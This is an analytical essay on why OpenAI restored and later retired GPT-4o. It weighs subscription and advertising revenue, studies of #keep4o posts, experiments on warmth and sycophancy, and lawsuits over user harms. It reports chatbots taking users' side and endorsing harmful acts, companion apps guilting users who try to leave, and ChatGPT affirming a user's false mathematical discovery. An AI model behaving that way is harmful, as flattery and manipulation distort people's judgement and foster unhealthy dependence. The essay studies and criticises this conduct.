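Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income, about 2.5 per cent in August according to a calculation in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. Spread over roughly a billion weekly users, annualized advertising revenue of $1 billion comes to a dollar per person per year, while a Plus subscriber pays $240. On those averages, OpenAI would need about 240 more users who see advertisements to make up for one lost subscription.

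ChatGPT's advertising has room to grow. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) cites data showing that fewer than half of eligible users see advertisements even in the most established markets (43.4 per cent in the United States). New Street Research expects commercial chats to rise from 45.9 billion in 2026 to nearly 380 billion in 2030. But Digiday also reports doubts about whether the advertisements bring in enough sales, and New Street thinks its estimate of $5 a click may be too high.

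The people who kept GPT-4o on Plus or Pro brought in none of this income, because OpenAI shows advertisements only on the free and Go plans. Conversations for comfort also bring in little directly, since advertisements appear beside questions about buying things and OpenAI promised to keep them away from sensitive subjects. But someone who opens ChatGPT every night for comfort will probably also ask it which running shoes to buy. Advertising therefore gives OpenAI a stronger reason than it had in August 2025 to care how often free users return, and a warm default model would do more to bring them back than an old model reserved for subscribers.

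Regulation creates an opposing incentive. Mint's *OpenAI's ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days* reported that the European Union designated ChatGPT a very large online service on the day of the $1 billion announcement. OpenAI then had four months to meet extra duties, including identifying and reducing risks to users' mental well-being.

### Could the money explain the restoration?

The income from the people still using GPT-4o in January was too small to explain much by itself. OpenAI stood to lose at most about 2 per cent of its revenue, and probably well under 1 per cent, and running the model and defending lawsuits would have used up part of that. In August the sum could have been several times larger, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it was.

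Restoring GPT-4o looked cheap, however, so even a modest fear of cancellations is enough to explain the decision financially. Suppose OpenAI's executives saw a one-in-ten chance that 5 per cent of subscribers would leave for a year, which would lose the company $420 million. The expected loss would be $42 million, which could easily exceed the cost of running GPT-4o for a few months. But the low cost would also have made it easier for OpenAI to be generous to its customers, so this calculation doesn't rule out the reason it gave.

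OpenAI almost certainly has the data to estimate how many subscribers it lost by replacing GPT-4o. GPT-5 reached accounts gradually, and Altman wrote on 8 August that the rollout was taking longer than planned, so for a short time some subscribers had lost GPT-4o while others still had it. If, over two days, 0.5 per cent of those without GPT-4o cancelled and 0.3 per cent of those with it did, the switch would have led an extra 0.2 per cent to cancel. Across 35 million subscribers, that is 70,000 cancellations and $16.8 million a year in lost revenue.

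The broken router would account for some of those cancellations. OpenAI could isolate the effect of losing GPT-4o by comparing subscribers who had mostly used that model with those who had mostly used o3, which disappeared on the same day, and by checking which of them subscribed again after 12 August. It could also use the same records to compare return rates. If people who still had GPT-4o cancelled less but returned no more often, OpenAI would have had a reason to restore the model that was unrelated to return rates.

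## What users' posts say about why they wanted GPT-4o

The best public evidence of why people wanted GPT-4o is what they wrote online, because revenue figures don't show whether a subscriber who threatened to cancel missed a writing tool, a confidant or the freedom to choose. Three studies sorted posts about GPT-4o by content, and a fourth tracked complaints on Reddit. All four found emotional attachment, but the three that counted it reported shares ranging from 15 to 78 per cent of posts.

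### Attachment in the first days

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 public English-language posts from 381 X accounts. The posts used the hashtag #keep4o and date from 6 to 14 August 2025, which covers both GPT-4o's removal and its restoration. Two researchers read every post and looked for ten features, such as treating the model as a companion or relying on it for work. A post could have several features or none.

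Lai found relational attachment in 402 posts (27 per cent), practical dependence in 192 (13 per cent) and both in 93 (6.3 per cent). More than half the posts had none of the ten features.

Some users thought of their companion as inseparable from the model. One, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For this user, GPT-5 was not the same companion, even in the same app. That may be why Lai found few posts about moving to another company's chatbot and many demanding that OpenAI reverse its decision.

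*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, over 90 per cent of them from X. Naito and GPT-5, the model people were complaining about, separately sorted the posts into six categories, and Naito settled the 27 disagreements. Attachment was the main content of 58 Japanese posts (78.4 per cent) and 29 English ones (38.2 per cent).

The gap is too large to be chance, but its cause is uncertain. Naito argues that it arises because Japanese culture defines the self more through relationships. The study didn't test this, and Japanese and English speakers who post about GPT-4o on X may differ in other ways. English users also posted more jokes and memes that fitted no category. Without the unclassifiable posts, attachment rises to 91 per cent in Japanese and 56 per cent in English, so humour explains little of the difference.

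### How much of the demand was about work?

Lai's figure of 13 per cent for practical dependence probably overstates how many people wrote about work, because it includes posts about "personal relevance", which means feeling valued, confident or understood. Lai counted 143 posts with that feature, 55 about productivity and one about relying on the model for decisions, so at least 136 of the 192 "practical" posts mention neither productivity nor decisions. (The codebook also lists one-sided emotional bonds under practical dependence, but Lai found those in 325 posts, so they can't be part of a total of 192.) The share of posts that are practical in the everyday sense of getting things done is closer to 4 per cent.

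*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger collection, which contains 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, sorted the posts using Wu's definitions. It labeled 57,419 posts as clear enough to classify and 22,879 as giving a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Each post could have up to two reasons.

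| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Posts | Share of posts with a reason | Share of all classifiable posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and continuing relationship | 8,403 | 36.7% | 14.6% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 7,002 | 30.6% | 12.2% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 6,691 | 29.2% | 11.7% |
| No equivalent alternative | 6,448 | 28.2% | 11.2% |
| Wider public or ethical value | 5,763 | 25.2% | 10.0% |
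| Personal support and shared working history | 2,597 | 11.4% | 4.5% |

The last row includes most mentions of help with work, study and creative projects, along with support in daily life. Of the people who gave that reason, 63 per cent also mentioned trust or a relationship. Someone who has drafted a novel with GPT-4o for a year may miss both the help and the relationship, and separating the two would be artificial. Other practical complaints probably fall under the quality of answers or the lack of an alternative, so 11 per cent is a low estimate of practical demand.

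People who use a campaign's hashtag have already joined the campaign, but *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) draws on 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI, comparing discussion before and after new models came out. After GPT-5 appeared, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points, the largest increase for any OpenAI release in the study. Users complained about losing a companion, but also about worse performance, inconsistent behaviour and disrupted routines for writing and coding.

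The Reddit study suggests that practical demand was larger than the hashtag posts imply. But Reddit's AI forums probably attract more technical users, and some of the performance complaints must come from GPT-5's faulty launch rather than a need for GPT-4o. When GPT-5.1 arrived in November, complaints about removed features and posts with emotional language both declined, though Rahimzadeh and colleagues saw calm rather than enthusiasm.

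### Objections to being moved without consent

Many people objected to the way OpenAI had made the change. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," wrote one user in Lai's collection. Lai tested whether people who complained about losing their choice also used the language of rights or grief. A program searched the posts for both kinds of language and for phrases about lost choice, from mild ones such as "button is gone" to ones suggesting coercion, such as "forced".

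Of the 72 posts that described an explicit or forced loss of choice, 30.6 per cent also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 per cent of the other posts. The two groups expressed grief at similar rates, 15.3 and 13.6 per cent. Nearly all of the difference in rights language came from 31 posts with coercive phrases, 16 of which used the language of rights. Lai calls this result suggestive, which seems right for so few posts. The word lists used to identify coercion and rights language are also close in meaning, since "removed without consent" counted as coercion and "consent" as rights language.

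The program missed most of what human readers noticed. Lai's accuracy figures imply that the readers found an explicit or forced loss of choice in about 340 posts, or 23 per cent, which is nearly as many as the posts that expressed attachment. Including milder complaints about sudden change brings the total to about 660 posts, or 45 per cent.

People could resent losing GPT-4o overnight whether they used it for programming or for companionship. In Wu's collection, about a third of those who appealed to users' rights gave no other reason. OpenAI could have met this objection in August by announcing a retirement date and keeping the old models in the menu until then.

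### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

The three studies that sorted posts about GPT-4o differ in almost every choice that affects a percentage.

| | Lai | Naito | Wu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,482 | 150 | 61,846 |
| Dates | 6–14 August 2025 | 8–9 August 2025 | August 2025 to March 2026 |
| Languages | English | Japanese, English | 38 |
| Who sorted them | two people | one person and GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini |
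| Labels per post | any of ten | one of six | up to two reasons |
| Attachment | 27% of all posts | 78% of Japanese, 38% of English | 37% of posts with a reason |

Changing the denominator alone can reverse the ranking. If we count only posts with at least one of Lai's ten features, Lai's figure for attachment rises from 27 to 66 per cent. If we count all of Wu's classifiable posts, Wu's figure falls from 37 to 15 per cent.

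The studies also categorize the same feelings differently. Suppose someone wrote, "4o was so warm, it got me through my thesis, and I cried when it went." Lai's readers could record both attachment and practical dependence. Naito could pick only one category and chose the more emotional one in unclear cases, so this post would count as attachment. Wu's program might label the post as being about answer style and personal support, but not attachment.

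Lai and Wu both searched X for #keep4o in August 2025 and collected many of the same posts, so adding their totals would count some people twice. Wu's collection covers a much longer period, and posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026. It may therefore reflect why people opposed the retirement more than what they wanted in August.

Sorting posts also involves judgement. Lai's published frequencies match the labels of the first reader, who found companionship in 334 posts, while the second reader found it in about 247. Wu has so far compared one human reader's labels for reasons with the majority label from five AI models on 200 posts, and found moderate to good agreement. Wu has not yet run the same tests on the labels for people's demands.

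### The supporters' case

Users gave practical reasons for wanting GPT-4o back. Some had built their work around it. A user who ran a creative business told OpenAI that losing this "partner" without notice was a heavy blow, and others found GPT-5 less inventive. Lai reports that users said they had spent substantial time learning the model's habits and how to phrase requests for it. That effort was lost when OpenAI replaced the model, even if the replacement was more capable.

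QbitAI (量子位), citing Forbes, reports that some autistic users relied on GPT-4o to sort out their feelings and put them into words. A change of tone could make it less usable for them.

Many users wrote that GPT-4o comforted them. One person credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression, and another turned to it whenever they felt low. In La Opinión's *Adiós a ChatGPT 4o* (2026), supporters mention help with emotional crises and with creative writing. Posts alone can't confirm that the model improved someone's health or that another model would have failed to, but it would also be careless to assume that all these people were mistaken about their own lives.

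The objection about consent is the strongest, because it holds whether or not the model was good for anyone. Paying customers had organized their work or their evenings around a product that the company withdrew overnight without asking them. OpenAI largely conceded this point when Altman called the sudden withdrawal a mistake. It doesn't mean OpenAI had to keep the model indefinitely. Of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, however, 42 per cent wanted continued access and only 12 per cent asked specifically for a fairer transition.

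### When attachment is the harm

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT models, interprets the protests over GPT-4o's withdrawal as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities. It also reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If so, the strength of the protests is not evidence that GPT-4o was good for its users. Doctors raised a related concern about ChatGPT's personalization with the Wall Street Journal.

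OpenAI shared part of this concern. On 26 August 2025, two weeks after restoring GPT-4o, it said GPT-5 was better than the older model at avoiding "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", according to Wu. In a November post that later disappeared, an OpenAI employee known online as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. Remarks like this help explain why 13 per cent of the posts that made a demand objected to how people portrayed GPT-4o's users.

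The critics' argument proves less than they sometimes suggest. People would also protest if they lost a good therapist, and their grief wouldn't show that the therapy had harmed them. Attachment is harmful if it displaces other relationships or damages someone's life. The posts are weakest as evidence of such harm, because Lai's two readers disagreed widely about how many showed signs of people replacing human contact with the chatbot. The first found 27 and the second about 114.

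The only estimate for ChatGPT as a whole comes from OpenAI, which reported in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, or roughly 1.2 million people, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. OpenAI looked for these signs in conversations and did not ask users how attached they felt.

When the signs are this rare, even a low rate of false alarms can distort the count. Suppose 1,500 people in a million are heavily attached, and a detector finds them all but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. It will flag about 2,500 people, 40 per cent of them wrongly. A detector that misses quiet or guarded users would instead make the estimate too low.

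The estimate also covers every model in ChatGPT, at a time when GPT-5 had been the default for more than two months, so it doesn't show how many people were attached to GPT-4o in August. Possible signs of attachment also don't prove harm. Still, a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a very large number of people. All the accounts in Wu's collection come to about 0.5% of 1.2 million.

### The campaign after the retirement

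According to QbitAI, the main petition to keep GPT-4o started in April 2025, before the removal, and had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026. It had about 21,000 when OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, as TechRadar's *« On l’a perdu »* reported at the time.

The campaign reached beyond English speakers. China blocks ChatGPT, but fans there used VPNs to get around the block. The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o* relays a Wired report that some of them threatened to cancel their subscriptions and wrote to OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank. They evidently believed that commercial pressure would work, but OpenAI retired the model anyway.

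A much smaller group is campaigning for OpenAI to release the model's weights. A petition for this, started on 2 February 2026, had 472 signatures by October. In 976 of the posts Wu collected (3.5 per cent of those with a demand), users asked for long-term preservation or independent use, a category that includes open weights. In the latest proposal, published on 7 October, a supporter called BlueBeba asks only for the finished model, not the data or methods behind it. He compared this to keeping a cooked dish without demanding the recipe.

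The coalition that asked for the weights in July argued that releasing them would be safe because OpenAI's own 2024 assessment had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action. None of those categories covers emotional reliance, the risk that most worries the model's critics. If the weights were public, OpenAI could no longer send people in distress to another model or withdraw GPT-4o if it did harm. Supporters may still think adults should be free to take that risk.

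### Emotional demand, practical demand or both

Posts are a poor guide to how many people had each reason, because those with the strongest feelings write the most. Ten accounts produced 28 per cent of the posts Lai studied, and one of them wrote 79. Suppose 900 subscribers miss GPT-4o for practical reasons and 100 for emotional ones. If 1 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second post about it once, there will be 9 practical posts and 20 emotional ones, so emotional reasons will account for 69 per cent of the posts but only 10 per cent of the subscribers.

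As Wu acknowledges, the reasons people give in their posts may not be their full motives. Someone embarrassed about loving a chatbot may write about consumer rights, and someone annoyed about a broken workflow may use the language of grief because it gets attention.

The restoration almost certainly served both emotional and practical demand. Emotional demand is better documented among the campaigners, but given the Reddit complaints, practical demand is unlikely to have been trivial. The restoration also addressed complaints from users who mainly objected to losing their choice of model, so the decision alone doesn't show which group OpenAI had in mind. If OpenAI acted to keep subscribers, it had little reason to distinguish between these groups.

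The routing that began in September 2025 separated the demands somewhat, because subscribers kept GPT-4o for ordinary tasks but could lose it in emotional conversations. Subscribers who wanted it only for work would have had little to complain about, but 5,746 posts in Wu's collection, about a fifth of those with a demand, opposed routing, safety restrictions or similar changes to the model's behaviour. Many of the people who wrote these posts described wanting a better conversation rather than a companion. Only 12 per cent of the posts mentioned trust or a relationship, while 39 per cent mentioned the lack of an equivalent alternative and 30 per cent the style or quality of the answers.

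## Experiments on whether validation brings people back

Posts about GPT-4o show what people thought they had lost, but not whether validation makes people return to a chatbot. The people who wrote them were already fond of the model, and it differed from GPT-5 in skill and familiarity as well as manner. An experiment can vary only the validation. If validation does raise return rates, a company that releases whichever candidate model brings the most people back will tend to release validating models, unless they fail some other test.

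### Preference, intention and return

Preferring a chatbot's answer or saying you would use it again is different from actually returning to it. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a quarrel with his brother. He shows a preference if he sees two answers and picks the one that takes his side, and he states an intention if he says he would use that chatbot again, but he has returned only if he later opens it again.

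He may like the flattering answer and intend to come back, but then forget about the app. Or he may resent being told he is unfair, call his brother anyway, and come back on Thursday because the advice worked.

The employees who described HH, the flattering candidate of April 2025, were talking about users actually returning to ChatGPT, but OpenAI's candidates probably differed in more than flattery. Outside researchers usually can isolate flattery but have no product whose return rate they can measure.

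### How often models take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, explicitly endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models were given 11,587 prompts. Of these, 3,027 were requests for advice and 6,560 were statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The other 2,000 were posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers decide who was at fault. In all 2,000, the strangers had decided that the writer was at fault.

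The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful acts. When users asked for advice, human replies endorsed them 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so "48% more".

The paper's headline figure is that models affirm users 49 per cent more often than people do. This is probably a gap in percentage points, because the Reddit posts were selected so that the human rate is zero, and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. On that reading, the models endorsed users in about 87 per cent of the advice cases.

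These rates leave out replies that took no clear side. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice counted, or 29 per cent. The rates therefore show which way models lean when they take a side, which they mostly don't do in ordinary advice. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same study reports that models still endorsed users far more than people did when replies were counted in other ways. It also specifies that the version of GPT-4o tested was from November 2024, so the result doesn't depend on the April update.

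### What flattering advice did to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, after registering their analysis plans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. For half of them, the researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and for the other half as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

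In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a quarrel from the Reddit forum and read a single reply that either took their side or did not. The table shows how many points higher or lower, on a seven-point scale, people scored when the reply took their side.

| Experiment | People | "I was in the right" | Willing to repair the conflict | Would use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
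| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

All these differences are statistically significant. They are smaller in the live chat, probably because people have firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. The measure of willingness to repair combined three statements, about apologizing, doing something to make things better and changing oneself.

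Participants who imagined a quarrel also wrote to the other person in it. After a reply that went against them, 75 per cent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent after a flattering reply. This is more informative than a rating because people wrote the apologies themselves, though nobody was going to receive them.

People in the live chat also rated the flattering model's answers 9 per cent higher in quality, and trusted its competence and integrity more. They did not seem to notice the flattery. According to the preprint, participants described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. If people can't tell when a chatbot is flattering them, they won't leave it for that reason. With the April version of GPT-4o, however, many users noticed the praise and mocked it.

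### How much the stated intention is worth

In the live chat, flattery raised people's intention to use the model again by 0.61 points, about 13 per cent of the other group's average rating. Judging from the margin of error, ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the effect is roughly 0.3 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to moderate. If we drew one person at random from each group, the flattered person would be keener to use the model again about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if flattery had no effect.

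A 13 per cent higher rating does not mean 13 per cent more returning users, because someone who moves from 5 to 6 on the scale may have come back anyway, and someone who moves from 2 to 3 may still stay away. The participants used a custom model inside a paid survey, so they had no app to go back to. The paper's abstract concludes that sycophancy "drives engagement". That may well be true, but the experiments measured what people said they would do, minutes after the conversation and before the advice had any consequences.

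The experiment also tested a sharper contrast than the one OpenAI faced. Half the participants heard from a model instructed to condemn them, whereas GPT-5 was only cooler than GPT-4o. The researchers had no neutral group because people often read neutral replies as agreement. A model that weighed both sides would probably lose less goodwill than one that found the user morally at fault, so 0.61 points is more likely to overstate than understate what OpenAI would lose by toning down flattery in a single conversation.

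Months of use could change the effect in either direction. A person who hears every evening that she is right may come to depend on hearing it, get bored, or start to doubt the advice when her quarrels go badly. An experiment that ends after eight rounds can't show which of these is most common.

The result still makes it more likely that choosing models by their return rates favours flattery. With the underlying model held constant, validation shifted preference and intention in the same direction. If intention even weakly predicts behaviour, a company with millions of users will see the difference in its return rates.

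### Four weeks with a chatbot

In a longer study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three ways of talking to the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, about 11 per person per day. The researchers measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

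The randomized comparisons showed no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. For example, people who had personal conversations were not detectably lonelier afterward than people who talked about something else.

With about 327 people for each way of talking, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations or more, but could easily have missed a smaller one. The engaging voice comes closest to what users liked about GPT-4o, but a chatbot can sound lively while giving people bad news, and the trial didn't vary how readily the chatbot agreed with people.

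The link between heavy use and worse outcomes appeared in this trial too, but only as a correlation, because Fang and colleagues let people decide how much to use the chatbot. To find out whether heavy use causes worse outcomes, researchers would have to limit some people's use, for example to ten minutes a day, and compare them with people who had no limit.

Even if the cause is unknown, the correlation is an argument against using time spent as a measure of success. Heavy use was not a sign that people were doing well, so a company that used this measure would count some of its unhappiest users as successes. The argument is weaker against return rates.

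*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, a smaller exploratory study on Microsoft's website, followed 149 people for five weeks. The researchers encouraged 89 of them to use ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini or Pi for social and emotional conversations, while the other 60 carried on as usual. The study reports that people felt significantly more attached. If people can become attached to any of four different products in five weeks, GPT-4o's users might have missed it even if it had not been unusually flattering.

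### Replies to a goodbye

A chatbot can also keep people talking without validating them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions (2025)* examined how companion apps, chatbots that act as friends or partners, respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had a GPT model play the user and, after four replies from the app, send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies to these farewells from each of six apps, including PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. In one, the chatbot implies that leaving will hurt it. In others, it presses the user with questions or ignores the goodbye.

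This part of the study measured only the apps' behaviour, because a program played the user and couldn't feel guilty. The tactics are aimed at the end of a session, so any immediate gain would be in time spent. They could raise or lower return rates. A woman who stays ten more minutes out of guilt may decide that night to delete the app. A company that judged its app by minutes of use would have a reason to keep such replies, while one that judged it by daily returns would have to weigh the extra minutes against users' resentment.

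Applying the results to GPT-4o would also require further evidence. Its users mostly praised it for understanding them, and a chatbot can do that without prolonging the conversation.

### Does training for warmth produce sycophancy?

After August 2025, OpenAI tried to give people GPT-4o's warmth without its flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a model for warmth also produces flattery in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They trained five models, including an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, on real conversations in which they had rewritten the chatbot's answers in a warmer style. The rewriting instructions, included in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to use caring language, reassure users and validate their feelings while keeping every fact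 the same.

The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions with known answers. The warm models made more mistakes on every set:

- medical questions: 8.6 percentage points more
- common misconceptions: 8.4 points more
- conspiracy theories: 5.4 points more
- general knowledge: 4.9 points more

The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', a relative increase of about 60 per cent. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably reflects the worst models or conditions. When users mentioned that they were sad, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points.

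To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a wrong belief to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was then 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. With neither a belief nor an emotion in the question, the gap was 6.8 points. So sycophancy, in the strict sense of agreeing with an opinion the user has stated, accounts for only about 4 of the 11 points.

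Training of any kind can make a model worse, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, curt style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth caused the warm models' additional errors. Apart from the smallest model, the warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the additional errors, much as OpenAI's tests had not detected the flattery in HH.

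The experiment shows that keeping a warm model from becoming sycophantic takes deliberate work. A company that makes its model warmer because users like it, and doesn't check what else has changed, should expect some sycophancy as well. But the researchers trained for warmth alone, so the experiment doesn't show that the two must go together. A company can try to counter sycophancy by also training on kind answers that tell the user he is wrong, or by penalizing factual errors.

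### Is it the warmth or the agreement?

One experiment by Cheng and colleagues separated friendliness from agreement. Each of the 804 participants read either a friendly, informal reply or a neutral, machine-like one about an imagined quarrel, and replies in either style could support or oppose the reader. GPT-4o wrote the friendly replies, including those that told people they were in the wrong, so it could disagree warmly when asked to.

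Only agreement had clear effects. People who read the friendly version were no more convinced that they were right, and no less willing to make amends, than people who read the neutral one. Nor did style significantly affect whether they would use the model again. The 2025 preprint had reported that friendliness slightly reduced the effect of agreement on willingness to use the model again, but the result was borderline, and the published version no longer reports it as significant after correcting for the number of tests.

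This is encouraging for safety, because a company can keep the friendly tone without distorting people's judgement, but it is less encouraging commercially. If agreement is what makes people want to come back, a company that removes it and keeps the warmth loses the more valuable of the two. OpenAI's warmer successors to GPT-4o would then have disappointed some of its users however friendly they sounded, which fits the complaints about GPT-5.2.

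I would not generalize too far from this. Warmth may matter little when someone reads one friendly paragraph from a stranger's chatbot, but a great deal when they talk to the same chatbot for a year.

### If empathy did not change, what did?

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested the complaint that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. It compared GPT-4o with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a small model from the same family as the one that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. o4-mini was included because of a configuration error, and the researchers kept the results. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six with a chatbot as a companion. The researchers ran each ten-message conversation five times with each model, which produced 2,100 replies. An automated system scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, four of which appear here.

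| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Keeping appropriate boundaries | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 |

The differences in empathy and boundaries could be due to chance. The newer models were better at noticing a crisis and worse at avoiding unsafe advice, and both differences are statistically significant.

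The models differed more in some conversations than their average scores suggest. In a conversation with a distressed 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for noticing the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In another, where a lonely retired person gradually came to depend on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score dropped from 10 to 4 by the eighth reply, while GPT-5-mini's stayed close to 10. GPT-4o did better in a conversation about panic attacks, where it scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

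If the scores are right, a model can respond to feelings as well as GPT-4o did and notice danger more reliably. This is evidence that warmth can be separated from at least one kind of unsafe behaviour. It is weaker evidence that warmth can be separated from sycophancy, which the system did not score. The definition of empathy included validation, so a reply that warmly confirmed a false belief could have scored well on empathy.

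The evidence that users were mistaken about GPT-5's coldness is weaker. The researchers gave all three models the same instruction, which included the words "Be warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations." People who opened ChatGPT on 7 August had given GPT-5 no such instruction. The experiment shows that a newer model can be as empathetic as GPT-4o when asked to be, but not how it behaves otherwise. It also tested GPT-5-mini, which is not the model those users used, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o rather than the one in ChatGPT a year later.

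The first author's company makes the scoring system, and nobody has yet checked its scores against those of human clinicians. The average scores were also close to 9 out of 10, which left little room to distinguish good replies from exceptional ones.

The researchers suggest that people remembered GPT-4o's best replies, because its replies varied more in quality than GPT-5-mini's. But GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more, and o4-mini's varied more than either model's, yet there was no comparable campaign for o4-mini. The researchers answer that few people used o4-mini for conversation, which may be true, but they didn't measure what anyone remembered.

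### A trial of GPT-4o against GPT-5

None of these experiments assigned people to GPT-4o or GPT-5 and then recorded how often they came back and how they were doing months later. Such a trial would need far more people than psychologists usually recruit. If 40 per cent of users return on a given day with one model, researchers would need about 38,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise to 41 per cent with the other. With 800 people in total, as in the live chat experiment, they could reliably detect only a rise of about 10 percentage points on a single day. Following people for many days would help, but OpenAI would still be much better placed to run the trial than anyone else. The company also has reason to care about differences too small for outsiders to detect, since one percentage point of 35 million subscribers is 350,000 people a day.

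The trial should include newcomers as well as existing GPT-4o users. Existing users who lose the model may come back less often just because the change disrupts their habits. Newcomers have no such habits, so a difference in how often they return to each model would reflect the models themselves.

It would also need more than two groups, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in too many ways for a comparison of the two to isolate the effect of validation. A third group could get GPT-5 told to be warm, and a fourth could get GPT-5 told to be warm and take the user's side. If the third group returned no more often than people with ordinary GPT-5 but the fourth did, agreement would be bringing people back. If the third and fourth groups returned equally often, warmth would be enough, and OpenAI could drop the flattery without losing many return visits.

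Measuring well-being is harder because people who stop using a chatbot also tend to stop answering its surveys. If GPT-4o kept its unhappiest users while GPT-5 lost them, a survey of remaining users would make GPT-4o look worse than it was. The researchers would have to follow up with everyone they had assigned to either model, including those who left.

Taking GPT-4o away at random from users who are attached to it could hurt some of them, so an ethical version of the experiment would use volunteers, give them notice and exclude people in crisis.

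## What the lawsuits allege about the restored model

Nobody has published a trial like that, but lawsuits over GPT-4o describe individual users in more detail than any experiment. Austin Gordon's case is the most relevant to whether the restoration did harm. He stopped using ChatGPT when OpenAI removed the model, started again when OpenAI restored it, and later died by suicide.

A complaint opens a lawsuit and sets out what the plaintiff hopes to prove, before any judge or jury has tested it. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It makes every other allegation, including all those about why OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable, "upon information and belief", which means that it thinks the allegation is true but may have no first-hand proof.

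Chat transcripts are better evidence because OpenAI has its own copies and could expose a plaintiff who altered one. But lawyers choose which excerpts to quote, and a few terrible replies don't show how the model behaved the rest of the time. Fuller analyses are rare. Florida cites one by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who examined the logs of Allan Brooks, a man ChatGPT had convinced that he had made a great mathematical discovery. Adler found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of their exchanges and flattered him in 91 per cent. Selective quotation can't explain those figures, though Brooks may have been an unusual user.

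### The cases by December 2026

Nearly a dozen lawsuits concerned GPT-4o in January 2026, according to *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (Dupré, 2026). Around the same time, a judge consolidated 13 California cases over harm to ChatGPT users. Consolidation lets one judge handle the steps the cases share, such as disputes over documents, but it doesn't mean the claims have merit.

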